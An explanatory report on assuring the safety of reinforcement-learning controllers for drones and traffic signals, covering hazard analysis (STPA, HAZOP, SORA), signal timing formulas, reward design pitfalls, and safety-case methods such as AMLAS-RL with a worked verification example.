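# Assuring the safety of learned controllers that run drones and traffic signals without human supervision

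## Learned controllers in drones and traffic signals, and why they are hard to vouch for

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands. A drone's controller sets the rotor speeds many times a second, and a traffic signal's controller decides which traffic gets a green light and for how long. Engineers have usually written a controller's rules by hand. In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer instead trains the controller by trial and error, mostly in simulation, to maximize a numerical reward. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of RL for traffic signals, dates the early methods to the 1980s and 1990s. The field grew in the 2010s, when neural networks (functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters) replaced tables that listed every situation separately.

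There is already decent evidence that RL controllers perform well. They have beaten expert human pilots in drone races. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026), RL cut average delay at a simulated intersection by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with well-tuned actuated control. Actuated control is the conventional method, which follows fixed rules to extend or end green lights when detectors sense vehicles. Real-world use is more limited. Chen and colleagues knew of no RL signal controller in service in 2022, though cities have since put some form of AI in charge of live signals. USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes one example. The widely used drone autopilot PX4 offers two neural-network flight modules, but its *Neural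 Network Control* page marks both as experimental.

Anyone who wants to run a learned controller without human supervision needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This argument is harder to write because the controller is learned.

### A drone and an intersection

Two invented systems illustrate the difficulty. One is a surveillance drone, a quadrotor (four rotors, no wings) that patrols at 15 m/s inside a geofence, a boundary on the map that it must not cross. It brakes at 3 m/s². Sensing, computing and rotor response delay braking by 0.5 s in total, so the drone flies another 7.5 m before it starts to brake, and then takes 5 s to stop.

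The other is a city intersection with 50 km/h approaches. A vehicle travels 20 m to clear it, and a pedestrian walks 14 m to cross. The controller makes a decision every 5 s. A car at the speed limit covers about 69 m in that time, so some other part of the equipment has to protect road users between decisions.

### How trial and error yields a policy

Researchers usually describe an RL problem as a loop. At each step the controller receives a *state*, a numerical description of the situation, and picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a *reward*, a numerical score for what just happened. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns states into actions.

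In Kwesiga and colleagues' signal controller, for example, the state is the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each currently green phase has been green. (A phase here is a movement with its own signal, such as the left turn from the main street.) The action is a choice among eight pairs of phases that can safely run together. The reward is the total delay of all vehicles on the approaches, divided by 300 s and made negative. A vehicle with 30 s of delay therefore lowers the reward by 0.1, and the highest possible reward is zero.

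A policy that always chose the action with the highest immediate reward would do badly, because clearing one queue now can build a worse one later. Training therefore aims to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards discounted. Kwesiga and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward 100 decisions away counts for about 37% of its full value. Their training method runs a simulated episode, checks which actions did better than expected, and adjusts the network's parameters to make those actions more likely. It limits how much one update can change the policy, since large changes tend to destroy what the network has already learned. Reinforcement learning in traffic simulators commonly takes thousands of such episodes.

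That reward counts only vehicles, so a person waiting at the 14 m crossing would not affect the score. This is a general hazard of RL because training optimizes whatever reward the designers wrote down, and they have to notice what they left out.

The simplest way to include safety in training is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the controller behaves unsafely. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, trained a simulated delivery vehicle this way. It gained reward for getting closer to its goal, lost 0.1 for each time step inside an unsafe zone, and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle, so one collision carried the same penalty as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. The designers had to choose that ratio, and a policy trained on it will accept some danger whenever the reward for progress outweighs the penalty.

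The constrained version of the problem keeps the two accounts separate. In the notation of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi, f^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^*) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost (say, the number of geofence crossings per flight), $d$ the limit on that cost, and $f^*$ the true behaviour of the physical system.

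The limit in this formula applies to an average, so, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, the guarantee is only statistical and does not rule out individual violations. If the example drone's designers set $d$ at 0.01 crossings per flight, a policy that leaves the geofence once in every hundred flights complies. At ten flights a day, that means a breach about every ten days. Imrie and colleagues' vehicle had to keep its collision probability to 0.1 per mission, and it met that requirement while hitting the obstacle in 7.56% of 1,000 trials. Nobody knows $f^*$ exactly, either, so a policy that satisfies the limit in a simulator has been shown to satisfy it only under the simulator's physics.

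### What the policy decides, and what sits beneath it

How much harm a bad policy can do depends a great deal on where in the machine the designers put it.

In signal control, the policy usually chooses from a small set of actions. According to Chen and colleagues, 62% of studies let it pick the next phase and its duration, while 32% have it adjust a repeating cycle, for instance the cycle's length or each phase's share of green time. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) has the policy allocate green time at a single simulated intersection, within realistic timing constraints.

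Conventional signal logic further restricts the controller's choices. In Kwesiga and colleagues' design, each green must last its minimum time and be followed by yellow and all-red clearance intervals. Both phases on one side of a "barrier" (broadly, the main street's movements on one side and the cross street's on the other) must end before any phase on the other side starts. Before each decision, the software works out which of the eight phase pairs these rules allow and reduces the probability of choosing any other pair to practically zero. A real signal cabinet also has a conflict monitor, independent hardware that forces flashing operation if conflicting greens or other faults appear. If these layers work, a poor policy should not be able to show green to two streams of crossing traffic, but it can still give a side street too little green time or build a queue back into the next junction.

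A drone's equipment is also layered, but designers can insert the policy at almost any level. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows the standard arrangement for multirotors as a cascade. A position controller compares the drone's position with its target and commands a velocity. A velocity controller turns that into an acceleration, which the software converts to a thrust and a tilt. An attitude controller then commands a rate of rotation, and a rate controller calculates the torque the motors must supply. The software limits several of these commands, including horizontal speed and total thrust.

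A policy that only picks waypoints leaves all of this in place. The policy in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) outputs total thrust and rotation rates, with only a conventional rate controller beneath it. PX4's *RAPTOR* page describes an experimental module whose network takes in position, orientation and velocities and outputs motor commands directly, decoupled from the rest of the autopilot's logic. This bypasses the speed limit in the position controller. If the example drone used a policy of this kind, its 15 m/s ceiling would hold only as far as the policy had learned to stay below it or someone had added a separate check.

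Placing a learned policy low in the control stack has advantages. PX4's developers argue that the classic cascade of controllers loses information between modules and needs expert tuning, and they report flying the same small network on real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. But each layer the policy replaces also enforces limits, and assuring safety requires somebody to rebuild those limits or show that they are unnecessary.

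### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A frozen policy has parameters that do not change after release. Most learned controllers are frozen. Ren and colleagues note that drone developers typically train a policy in simulation, randomly varying the physics to cover conditions the drone may meet in the real world, and then keep the policy fixed in flight. Online adaptation is any change in a controller's behaviour made after release using data gathered in service, whether within seconds during flight or months later through retraining.

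The word "adaptive" blurs this distinction because it is applied to several kinds of controller. Signal engineers have long used it for systems such as SCATS and SCOOT, which retime whole networks of signals using detector data and traffic models. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) explains that classical adaptive flight control adds a running estimate of outside disturbances to a fixed controller. *WAND* (2026) pairs a navigation policy with a wind estimator so that the drone moves differently in different winds. PX4 also calls RAPTOR adaptive, because it copes with unfamiliar airframes without retuning. RAPTOR's parameters stay fixed, but its network has an internal memory that changes as the drone flies.

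A policy can respond to traffic or wind in these ways without learning in service. When a product is sold as adaptive, it is useful to ask whether anything changes the policy's parameters after release. If nothing does, the policy in the field is the same one the testers had, though they may need long test runs to see how its memory behaves.

Some policies change during flight. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) updated a hovering policy while a real drone was in the air, and two or three updates were enough to compensate for an uneven wind. Ren and colleagues used in-flight learning to make a drone faster. Their system collects flight data, corrects its model of the drone, improves the policy in that model, starting from the drone's current state, and then flies the drone with the updated policy. Peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 s of flight. In an inspection task in strong wind,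 two minutes of this training cut the mission time by 42%.

They make a serious argument against freezing the policy. Batteries run down and hardware wears, and a fixed policy cannot learn from either, so its designers must leave wide safety margins everywhere. Freezing therefore reduces performance, and sometimes reliability, but it gives reviewers a fixed policy to examine.

### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

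Assuring machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance," according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Technical Discipline* page on the subject. Three properties of learned controllers explain why.

*A learned controller's parameters cannot be traced to requirements.* In conventional practice, a designer breaks a requirement for the whole aircraft into requirements for each system, then for each component, and a reviewer can follow the links in both directions. Similarly, if a traffic signal's green must last some minimum time, an engineer can point to the timer that enforces it. With a learned component, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states, "those links are broken". The lowest-level requirements are the trained network itself, whose individual parameters have no meaning in terms of the higher-level requirements.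 Even in the drone controller RAPTOR, which has only 2,084 parameters, a reviewer could not find the one that keeps the drone level.

The gap also affects failure analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can go wrong and trace the effects. The FAA warns that engineers may not be able to identify a learned component's anomalous behaviour in advance. Imrie and colleagues add that single decisions are a poor basis for judging an RL controller. A turn towards the geofence is harmless when the drone has plenty of room, but after several similar turns it may make a breach unavoidable. The reviewer therefore has to judge sequences of decisions, and there are far more possible sequences than single decisions.

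*Behaviour depends on the training conditions.* Kwesiga and colleagues trained one signal policy on a single pattern of trips through an intersection. It did well on similar patterns but got worse when demand differed substantially. A second policy, trained on varied patterns, beat actuated control even on demand very unlike anything it had seen. Broad training helped, although both results come from a hypothetical intersection with uncalibrated driver behaviour. A drone controller showed the same weakness. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an RL flight controller tracked its path better than a conventional one in normal flight, but got worse under physical disturbances outside its training.

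Hand-written software can also meet conditions its programmers never considered, but they can usually say which conditions they assumed. A learned policy's assumptions are built into the simulator and the mix of training episodes, so the simulator becomes part of the evidence. Imrie and colleagues require it to reproduce the real dynamics accurately and to cover the operating environment. The FAA expects the developer of a frozen system to consider, before release, the full range of conditions the product will meet in its lifetime. Those declared conditions (weather, traffic, speed, place, state of the equipment) make up the operating domain, and test results provide little evidence of how the controller will behave outside it.

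*Learning after testing changes the system that was tested.* The FAA separates "learned AI", which is static in use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. A product still counts as learned AI if the designer retrains it offline and puts every new version through assurance before release. For a system that learns in operation, the FAA concedes in its roadmap that "it is not possible to qualify each version" and that the assurance must cover the learning process itself, which it regards as a research topic. Test results for such a system can quickly go out of date. Ren and colleagues' drone went from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in less than two minutes. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the drone would then need about 13 times the distance to stop at the same deceleration, and a safe distance from a wall measured at the start of the flight would no longer be safe.

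The FAA expects its existing regulations to work for AI that no longer learns once deployed. Those regulations require a system to perform its intended function and its failures to stay within acceptable limits. However, the FAA finds the guidance on how to show compliance inadequate. It thinks new regulations may be necessary for systems that keep learning during operation.

### Where each machine can retreat to

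If nobody can fully vouch for a policy, a lot rests on what happens when it fails, and here the two machines differ sharply.

A traffic signal has a safe state that works without the controller. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), California's version of the federal rules, requires every signal to have an independent flasher. The flashing must continue even if someone switches off or removes the controller, the conflict monitor or both, so the learned policy has no further effect once flashing begins. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* guidance calls for flashing red on all approaches after a malfunction. Traffic then slows as drivers take turns. The switch to flashing also carries some risk, because the rule that a yellow must follow a green covers programmed changes, whereas the monitor can start the flashing at any moment. A driver approaching the example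 intersection at 50 km/h could see green turn straight to flashing red.

A drone in the air has nothing comparable. Cutting the motors drops it on whatever is below. Hovering takes continuous sensing and control, and it drains the battery. If RAPTOR's target positions stop arriving for 200 ms, the module makes the drone hover by setting its current position, at zero velocity, as the new target. That is sensible when the data link is lost, but it doesn't help when the policy is faulty, because the same learned network has to do the hovering. The example drone, at 15 m/s, would need 5.5 s under reliable control just to reach a standstill, and would then still have to find clear ground and land.

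## Listing the hazards and setting the limits on the controller

Before engineers design a fallback, they need to list what it must prevent. They begin with losses, the outcomes nobody will accept. For both drones and traffic signals, the worst loss is a death or serious injury, followed by property damage and then failure to do the job. Engineers then work back from each loss to the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A drone outside its geofence is a hazard even over an empty field, because the designers can control where it flies but not who is underneath.

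The surveillance drone has three obvious hazards: getting too close to another aircraft, coming down out of control over people, and leaving the geofence. The analysis should also treat a lost radio link and a low battery as conditions that change which commands are safe. For example, continuing the patrol becomes dangerous when the battery is nearly empty.

### From hazards to commands

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse" to each function of a design to identify possible deviations. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what would prevent it.

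In *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*, Ryan, Badyal and colleagues used guide words on a drone that inspects newly blasted mine tunnels and has to fly home alone if it loses the pilot's signal. Their first design records the pilot's commands and plays them back in reverse. The guide word "omission" led them to consider a command missing from the recording, which could result from a failure to record it or an error in the command queue, among other causes. They added requirements to check that the route is plausible, timestamp every command, and hover when the drone's status is uncertain. This works because the software handles named commands that people can examine one at a time, whereas a neural network has nothing comparable between its inputs and outputs.

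System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. It suits learned controllers because a policy can crash a drone even when every part works as built. The team defines the losses and hazards, then draws the control structure, which shows which components command others and what feedback they receive. Next it looks for *unsafe control actions*, cases where giving or withholding a command leads to a hazard in a particular context. The four types are failing to give a needed command, giving a harmful one, giving one at the wrong time, and stopping one too soon or applying it for too long. Finally, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen and writes constraints to prevent it.

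For the low-battery case, suppose the example drone is 3 km from base, flies at an airspeed of 15 m/s, and has an operating domain that allows winds up to 5 m/s. It gets home in 200 s in still air, but needs 300 s against the strongest permitted headwind, which cuts its ground speed to 10 m/s. One unsafe control action is therefore *the policy continues the patrol when the battery holds less than 300 s of flight plus a landing reserve*. The command to return then comes too late, and the drone may lose power over people.

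The drone could run out of charge before it gets home because the battery gauge reads high or the policy's inputs don't include wind. Every simulated flight may also have ended after a fixed time, so that training never included an empty battery. The drone must therefore turn for home while the battery still holds enough charge for the trip against the strongest permitted wind, plus the reserve. A few lines of ordinary software can calculate that, so there is little reason to leave the decision to the policy.

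If the link has failed as well, nobody can order the return from the ground. In Ryan and colleagues' mine, landing on the spot risked igniting methane or coal dust, so their drone had to attempt the flight home. If it found no path, it was to hover at the nearest survey marker and land there only if the link stayed down and its flying time ran out. In a city, the ground below might be a busy road, so the operator should choose landing sites before take-off.

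### Adapting STPA to a learned policy

The control structure in STPA is hard to model when a single network turns sensor readings into actions. A conventional drone has separate modules for navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and a team can analyse each one. A single network cannot be divided this way, and its whole range of states and actions is too large to analyse at once.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divide the mission instead of the controller. They trained one policy for a simulated delivery drone in a forest, then tested it separately on take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They ran experiments to find the causes of unsafe actions. The method calls for disturbing the sensors, actuators and weather, and recording what goes wrong.

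In the obstacle test, the drone had to get past a tree. It succeeded in 100% of flights in calm air, 95% at a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. The researchers attributed the failures in wind mainly to avoidance commands that were too weak or too strong. They concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles like those in training.

That conclusion is too generous. At the proposed limit the drone failed about one flight in 20, and the team typically ran only 20 flights per condition, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a fairly high failure rate. The success score also did not capture every violation, since the drone scored 100% in calm air despite coming closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m. Still, the procedure shows how to set the limits of an operating domain from evidence, and it can help identify what to change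 in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

Engineers still choose the mission phases by hand. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests depend on the simulator's accuracy and may miss rare failures. The phases also leave out hazards that arise during development, such as those from poor training data. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) extend the analysis to the development process to cover such hazards. They demonstrated their version on automatic emergency braking in cars, not on an RL controller.

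### Grading the drone's risks with SORA

For drones, the specific operations risk assessment (SORA) helps an operator work out how much evidence each listed hazard calls for. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, publishes it, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted the current version in September 2025. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion where air traffic control separates the traffic.

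Ground risk depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the highest population density beneath it. Suppose the example drone is under 1 m across and cannot command more than 25 m/s. It falls in ground risk class 5 over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, and in class 6 over a city centre with up to 50,000. Each step up in class means roughly ten times the risk. The operator can subtract one class if most people are under roofs the drone would not penetrate, and one or two more for a proven way of softening the impact, such as a parachute.

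Patrolling more slowly does not lower the class at this stage, because the method bases it on the highest airspeed the drone can command. A policy that drives the motors directly would therefore need a separate speed limiter to justify the class.

Air risk runs from class *a*, where a drone will hardly ever meet a crewed aircraft, to class *d*. The class depends on altitude, nearby airports, the type of airspace, and whether the ground below is urban. A pilot who keeps the drone in sight satisfies the collision-avoidance requirement in every class. Without such a pilot, a drone in class *b* or above needs a system to detect and avoid other aircraft. Below 500 feet in class *b*, JARUS expects the avoidance manoeuvre to be mostly a rapid descent, which the policy must not be able to block.

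The ground and air classes together determine an assurance level from I to VI. If the shelter of roofs lowers the suburban drone's ground class by one, to 4, its assurance level is III with air class *b* or IV with air class *c*. The level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which include a suitable radio link and measurable weather limits.

SORA also adds layers to the geofence. In EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), normal flight stays inside a "flight geography". A contingency volume surrounds it, and a drone that enters this volume must turn back or land safely. A drone that has left the contingency volume should end its flight within a strip of ground around it. By default the strip is as wide as the drone's flying height, so a drone flying at 60 m needs a 60 m strip. The fallback controller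 has to brake early enough to stay within these margins.

SORA has a large gap for unattended learned controllers. JARUS intends it for all levels of automation, but EASA's version counts an operation as in control when the *remote crew* can manage the situation. Six of the 17 objectives concern the crew, human error or the human interface, and none mentions learned software. SORA also leaves collisions between drones to a later edition. An operator can use it to determine how much assurance a flight needs, but not how to get that assurance from a neural network.

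### Hard rules at the intersection

The signals at an intersection must never show green to conflicting movements at the same time. They must always complete the minimum green, yellow and all-red intervals, and give pedestrians who have started to cross time to finish.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives formulas for several of these in FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an edition it has since replaced. On a level road the yellow lasts

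$$Y = t + \frac{v}{2a} = 1 + \frac{13.9}{2 \times 3.05} \approx 3.3\ \text{s},$$

where $t$ is the driver's reaction time, $v$ the approach speed (50 km/h is 13.9 m/s) and $a$ a comfortable deceleration. A driver who reacts in 1 s and then brakes at 3.05 m/s² stops in about 46 m. At a steady 50 km/h, those 46 m take 3.3 s. Anyone farther away can stop, and anyone closer can reach the intersection before the red. FHWA's own table gives 3.2 s at 30 mph and 3.6 s at 35 mph, which agrees with the result, since 50 km/h is 31 mph. Getting this right has a measurable benefit: FHWA credits well-timed yellows with 36–50% less red-light running.

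The all-red interval lets the last vehicle clear the intersection. For a crossing of width $W$ and a vehicle of length $L$,

$$R = \frac{W+L}{v} = \frac{20+6}{13.9} \approx 1.9\ \text{s}.$$

The National Academies give 6 m as a typical vehicle length. FHWA treats the red clearance interval as optional and reports no consensus on its duration. Some agencies shorten it by a second because drivers on the other street take time to react to their green light.

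Pedestrian clearance is the crossing distance divided by walking speed:

$$P = \frac{14}{1.07} \approx 13.1\ \text{s}.$$

The speed of 1.07 m/s is 3.5 feet per second, a value FHWA cites from research. This is slower than the 4 feet per second in the national standard of the time, but 15% of pedestrians walk at 3.5 feet per second or slower, according to Arizona's transportation department, ADOT (2019). These pedestrians are more likely to finish crossing if the 13.1 s ends before the yellow starts, because the yellow and all-red then add 5.2 s. Some agencies instead count those intervals as part of the 13.1 s.

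One unsafe control action is *ending the main street's green while a pedestrian is still crossing the side street*. In an example with these numbers, a pedestrian steps off the kerb just as the walk signal ends, and the policy switches to the side street at its next decision, 5 s later. The pedestrian has 5 s of green, 3.3 s of yellow and 1.9 s of all-red, or 10.2 s in total. At 1.07 m/s, they cover 10.9 m in that time, so they are still 3.1 m short of the far kerb when side-street traffic gets its green. This happens even though no vehicle signals conflicted and the yellow and all-red were both correct.

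The policy might do this because its inputs do not include pedestrians or because its reward counts only vehicles. In either case, once a walk signal has started, fixed logic must hold the green until the pedestrian clearance is complete. If the crossing has no push button, the minimum green must cover both the walk signal, typically 7 s, and the clearance, which together take about 20 s, or four of the controller's decision intervals.

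### Harms that build up

A signal controller can keep a side street waiting too long, or let a queue grow until it blocks the previous junction, through a series of decisions that are each legal. An ambulance may get stuck in such a queue.

A long green can cause such a blockage quickly. FHWA allows about 7.6 m of road per queued car, so a 150 m lane to the next junction holds about 20 cars. By its rule of thumb, 20 queued cars need 43 s of green to move off, so one green of that length fills an empty lane if the next signal stays red. A policy rewarded only for traffic on its own approaches would score well for sending those cars on.

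Conventional control limits waits with a maximum green, which also protects against a broken detector that keeps registering a car. If four stages take turns, each with at most 50 s of green and 5.2 s of yellow and all-red, a waiting driver gets a green in under three minutes. This guarantee depends on the fixed order. A policy that can choose any stage next could stay within every maximum green and still alternate between two busy stages forever, so it needs a separate limit on how long any movement can wait. It also needs a rule to stop it from sending cars into a full lane.

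### Why the reward cannot set the limits

A reward that leaves out a hazard can make the hazard worthwhile. Consider a reward that subtracts one point for every vehicle-second of delay since the last decision, with the same discount factor of 0.99 that Kwesiga and colleagues used. One car stuck on the side street adds 5 points of delay per decision. If it waits forever, the discounted total is

$$5 + 5(0.99) + 5(0.99)^2 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-0.99} = 500.$$

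Suppose that serving the car would hold up 30 main-street cars for 20 s each, for a penalty of 600 points. As long as the main street stays that busy, the highest-scoring policy never serves the car, so even a perfectly trained controller would leave the driver waiting. Kwesiga and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because it counts a vehicle's whole accumulated delay again at every decision, so the penalty for leaving a car waiting keeps growing. But it gives an ambulance's delay no more weight than any other vehicle's.

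*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports more collisions in simulation under RL signal controllers than under conventional ones. Many such controllers learn only to reduce delay. One danger the paper examines is the *permitted* left turn, where drivers turn across oncoming traffic whenever they see a gap. Allowing this turn reduces delay, but under US guidelines cited in the paper, it is unsafe when oncoming traffic is faster than about 45 mph. A check for conflicting greens would not stop a controller from allowing the turn at such speeds, because both movements may legally have green together.

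Penalizing crashes in the reward may not be enough to prevent them. Du and colleagues argue that the results are highly sensitive to the size of the penalty, and that even a well-trained model may break the rules. Crashes are also rare in training. If a hazard occurs in one episode in 100,000, a training run of 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of never including it, in which case a penalty of any size has no effect.

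Penalties are still useful because they can teach a policy to stay away from limits, so other software rarely has to correct it. Du and colleagues warn that if a safety rule corrects the policy too often during training, the policy may fail to converge. But a penalty only influences what the policy learns, so anything that must never happen needs a limit outside the policy that applies whatever the policy has learned.

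### Declaring the domain and dividing the decisions

The operating domain follows from the hazard analysis, though engineers often draft it first, as Ryan and colleagues did for their mine. For the drone, it would cover wind, visibility, satellite reception, battery condition and the people below. Each condition with a limit needs a way to be measured. A drone can't stay within a wind limit, for example, without a measurement of the wind. Some limits depend on people, such as Ryan and colleagues' requirement that nobody add or move objects in the inspection area during a flight.

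The intersection's domain would include traffic levels, working detectors, the absence of roadworks and approach speed. If drivers usually approach at 60 km/h, the yellow formula gives 3.7 s, so the 3.3 s setting is too short even though the controller hasn't changed.

Within that domain, the designers decide what the policy may control. A sensible division for the two examples would be:

| Decision | Learned policy | Fixed logic outside the policy |
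|---|---|---|
| Drone's route and speed | Chooses | Caps the speed and turns the drone back before the geofence |
| Avoiding aircraft | No control | Commands the manoeuvre |
| Returning home | May return early | Commands the return on low battery or lost link |
| Landing site | No control | Selects from a list the operator prepared |
| Next green | Chooses from the permitted options | Excludes conflicts and full exit lanes, and enforces the longest wait |
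| End of a green | Chooses within limits | Enforces the minimum, the maximum and pedestrian clearance |
| Yellow and all-red | No control | Times both intervals |
| Approaching ambulance | No control | Interrupts the normal sequence |

This division reduces performance somewhat. A policy with more freedom might find a better landing site or clear a path for an ambulance with less disruption, but every decision it takes over adds to the proof required in the safety case. The policy still makes the decisions where learning can help most, such as routing the patrol and dividing green time, and where a single mistake should do little harm as long as the fixed limits hold.

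## Building the safety case

An operator who wants to run a controller unattended has to convince somebody else, usually a regulator or a city's traffic engineers, that its safety limits work. A safety case sets out the reasons to believe they do. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to three disasters in Britain: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railways, nuclear plants and medical device makers, among others, now use safety cases.

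### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case is built from *claims*, which are true-or-false statements such as "the drone stays inside its geofence in winds up to 5 m/s". *Evidence* is the factual material used to support a claim, such as test results, calculations or inspection records. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. An *assumption* is a claim made without support.

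Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety case templates at the British consultancy Adelard, add a *side claim* to each step of the argument to justify the inference. For example, a thousand simulated flights that stay inside the geofence support a claim about real flights only if the simulated drone flies like the real one. That condition is the side claim, and it needs its own evidence.

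A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a flight log in which the drone crossed the boundary in a 4 m/s wind. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the discovery that the simulator had no gusts. The drone may still be safe, but the thousand simulated flights no longer support the claim.

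Most authors draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones. Rounded boxes give context, such as the definition of "acceptably safe", and circles at the bottom hold evidence. A diamond marks a claim that still needs work. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) gives a simple example for heating system software. The top goal is that the system is safe at all times. Three goals sit beneath it. One covers the control function, one covers the function that monitors it, and the third states that the two are independent.

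Large argument trees become hard to follow, so Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument. For the example drone, the risk argument would cover what directly prevents a breach, such as braking early enough. The confidence argument would cover the quality of the braking tests, and the operational argument would cover what staff do, such as checking the wind before take-off.

### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

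AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out the evidence developers should collect while they build a machine-learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). They designed it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian braking system. Imrie and colleagues adapted the method for reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL.

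| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Change for RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | Requirements the learned component must meet | None |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements from scoping | Requirements that RL engineers can build to | These overlap with the system's own requirements, because they concern sequences of actions |
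| 3. Data management | The RL requirements | Data requirements with a justification; plans for training, internal testing and verification | The three plans replace fixed datasets |
| 4. Learning | The RL requirements; training and internal test plans | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The log records the reward function |
| 5. Verification | The policy, the RL requirements and the verification plan | Verification results and a log | Tests look for unsafe behaviour that the reward may not reveal |
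| 6. Deployment | System requirements and descriptions, the policy, realistic scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log covers sequences of states |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern with evidence from that stage. Together, the filled-in patterns make up the safety argument for the learned component. If a later stage exposes a problem, the team repeats an earlier stage.

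The biggest change is in stage 3. A supervised model's data exists before training starts, so reviewers can inspect it. An RL policy generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so reviewers have to examine how the data is produced. Imrie and colleagues apply AMLAS's four tests of data quality to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must be accurate and complete, and it must supply inputs like those of the deployed sensors (relevance). The training plan must return the policy to some states often enough (balance).

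An independent team writes the verification plan. The developers do not see it while they build the policy, so they cannot tune the policy to pass.

### The vehicle that passed its own team's tests

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on their simulated delivery vehicle. It starts with 250 units of energy, which run down at a constant rate, and there are eight unsafe zones to avoid. The first stage produced three requirements:

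- **SR1:** the vehicle reaches its destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2:** the vehicle is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps.
- **SR3:** the vehicle must avoid hitting the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1".

The developers ran 1,000 trials with objects in random places. The verification team then ran 500 random trials of its own, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2–0.3 m from the obstacle. For model checking, the team recorded another 5,000 trials, reduced them to a simplified set of states with a probability for each move between them, and used software to calculate the results from that model.

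| Measure | Limit | Developers' trials | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements on average when it started from random positions, but it failed SR1 and SR2 when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues count this as a failed verification and advise going back to stage 3. That seems right, since the vehicle's operating domain allows objects anywhere and so includes starts near the obstacle.

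Even the passes are weak evidence. A policy with a true success rate of only 58% would score 60.2% or better in 1,000 trials about one time in 12. The 60% target is also low. In about a third of the developers' trials, the vehicle ran out of energy without arriving or crashing.

The wording of SR3 is also a problem, because a vehicle that avoids the obstacle only one time in ten would literally satisfy it. Imrie and colleagues clearly mean a collision probability of at most 0.1, which is the limit in their model-checking formula. However, the published formulas swap the outcome codes. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as arrival, but the formulas require code 2 in at least 60% of missions and code 3 in at most 10%, which describes a vehicle that usually crashes. The reported results suggest that the team checked the intended properties, but reviewers should not have to infer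 this from the results.

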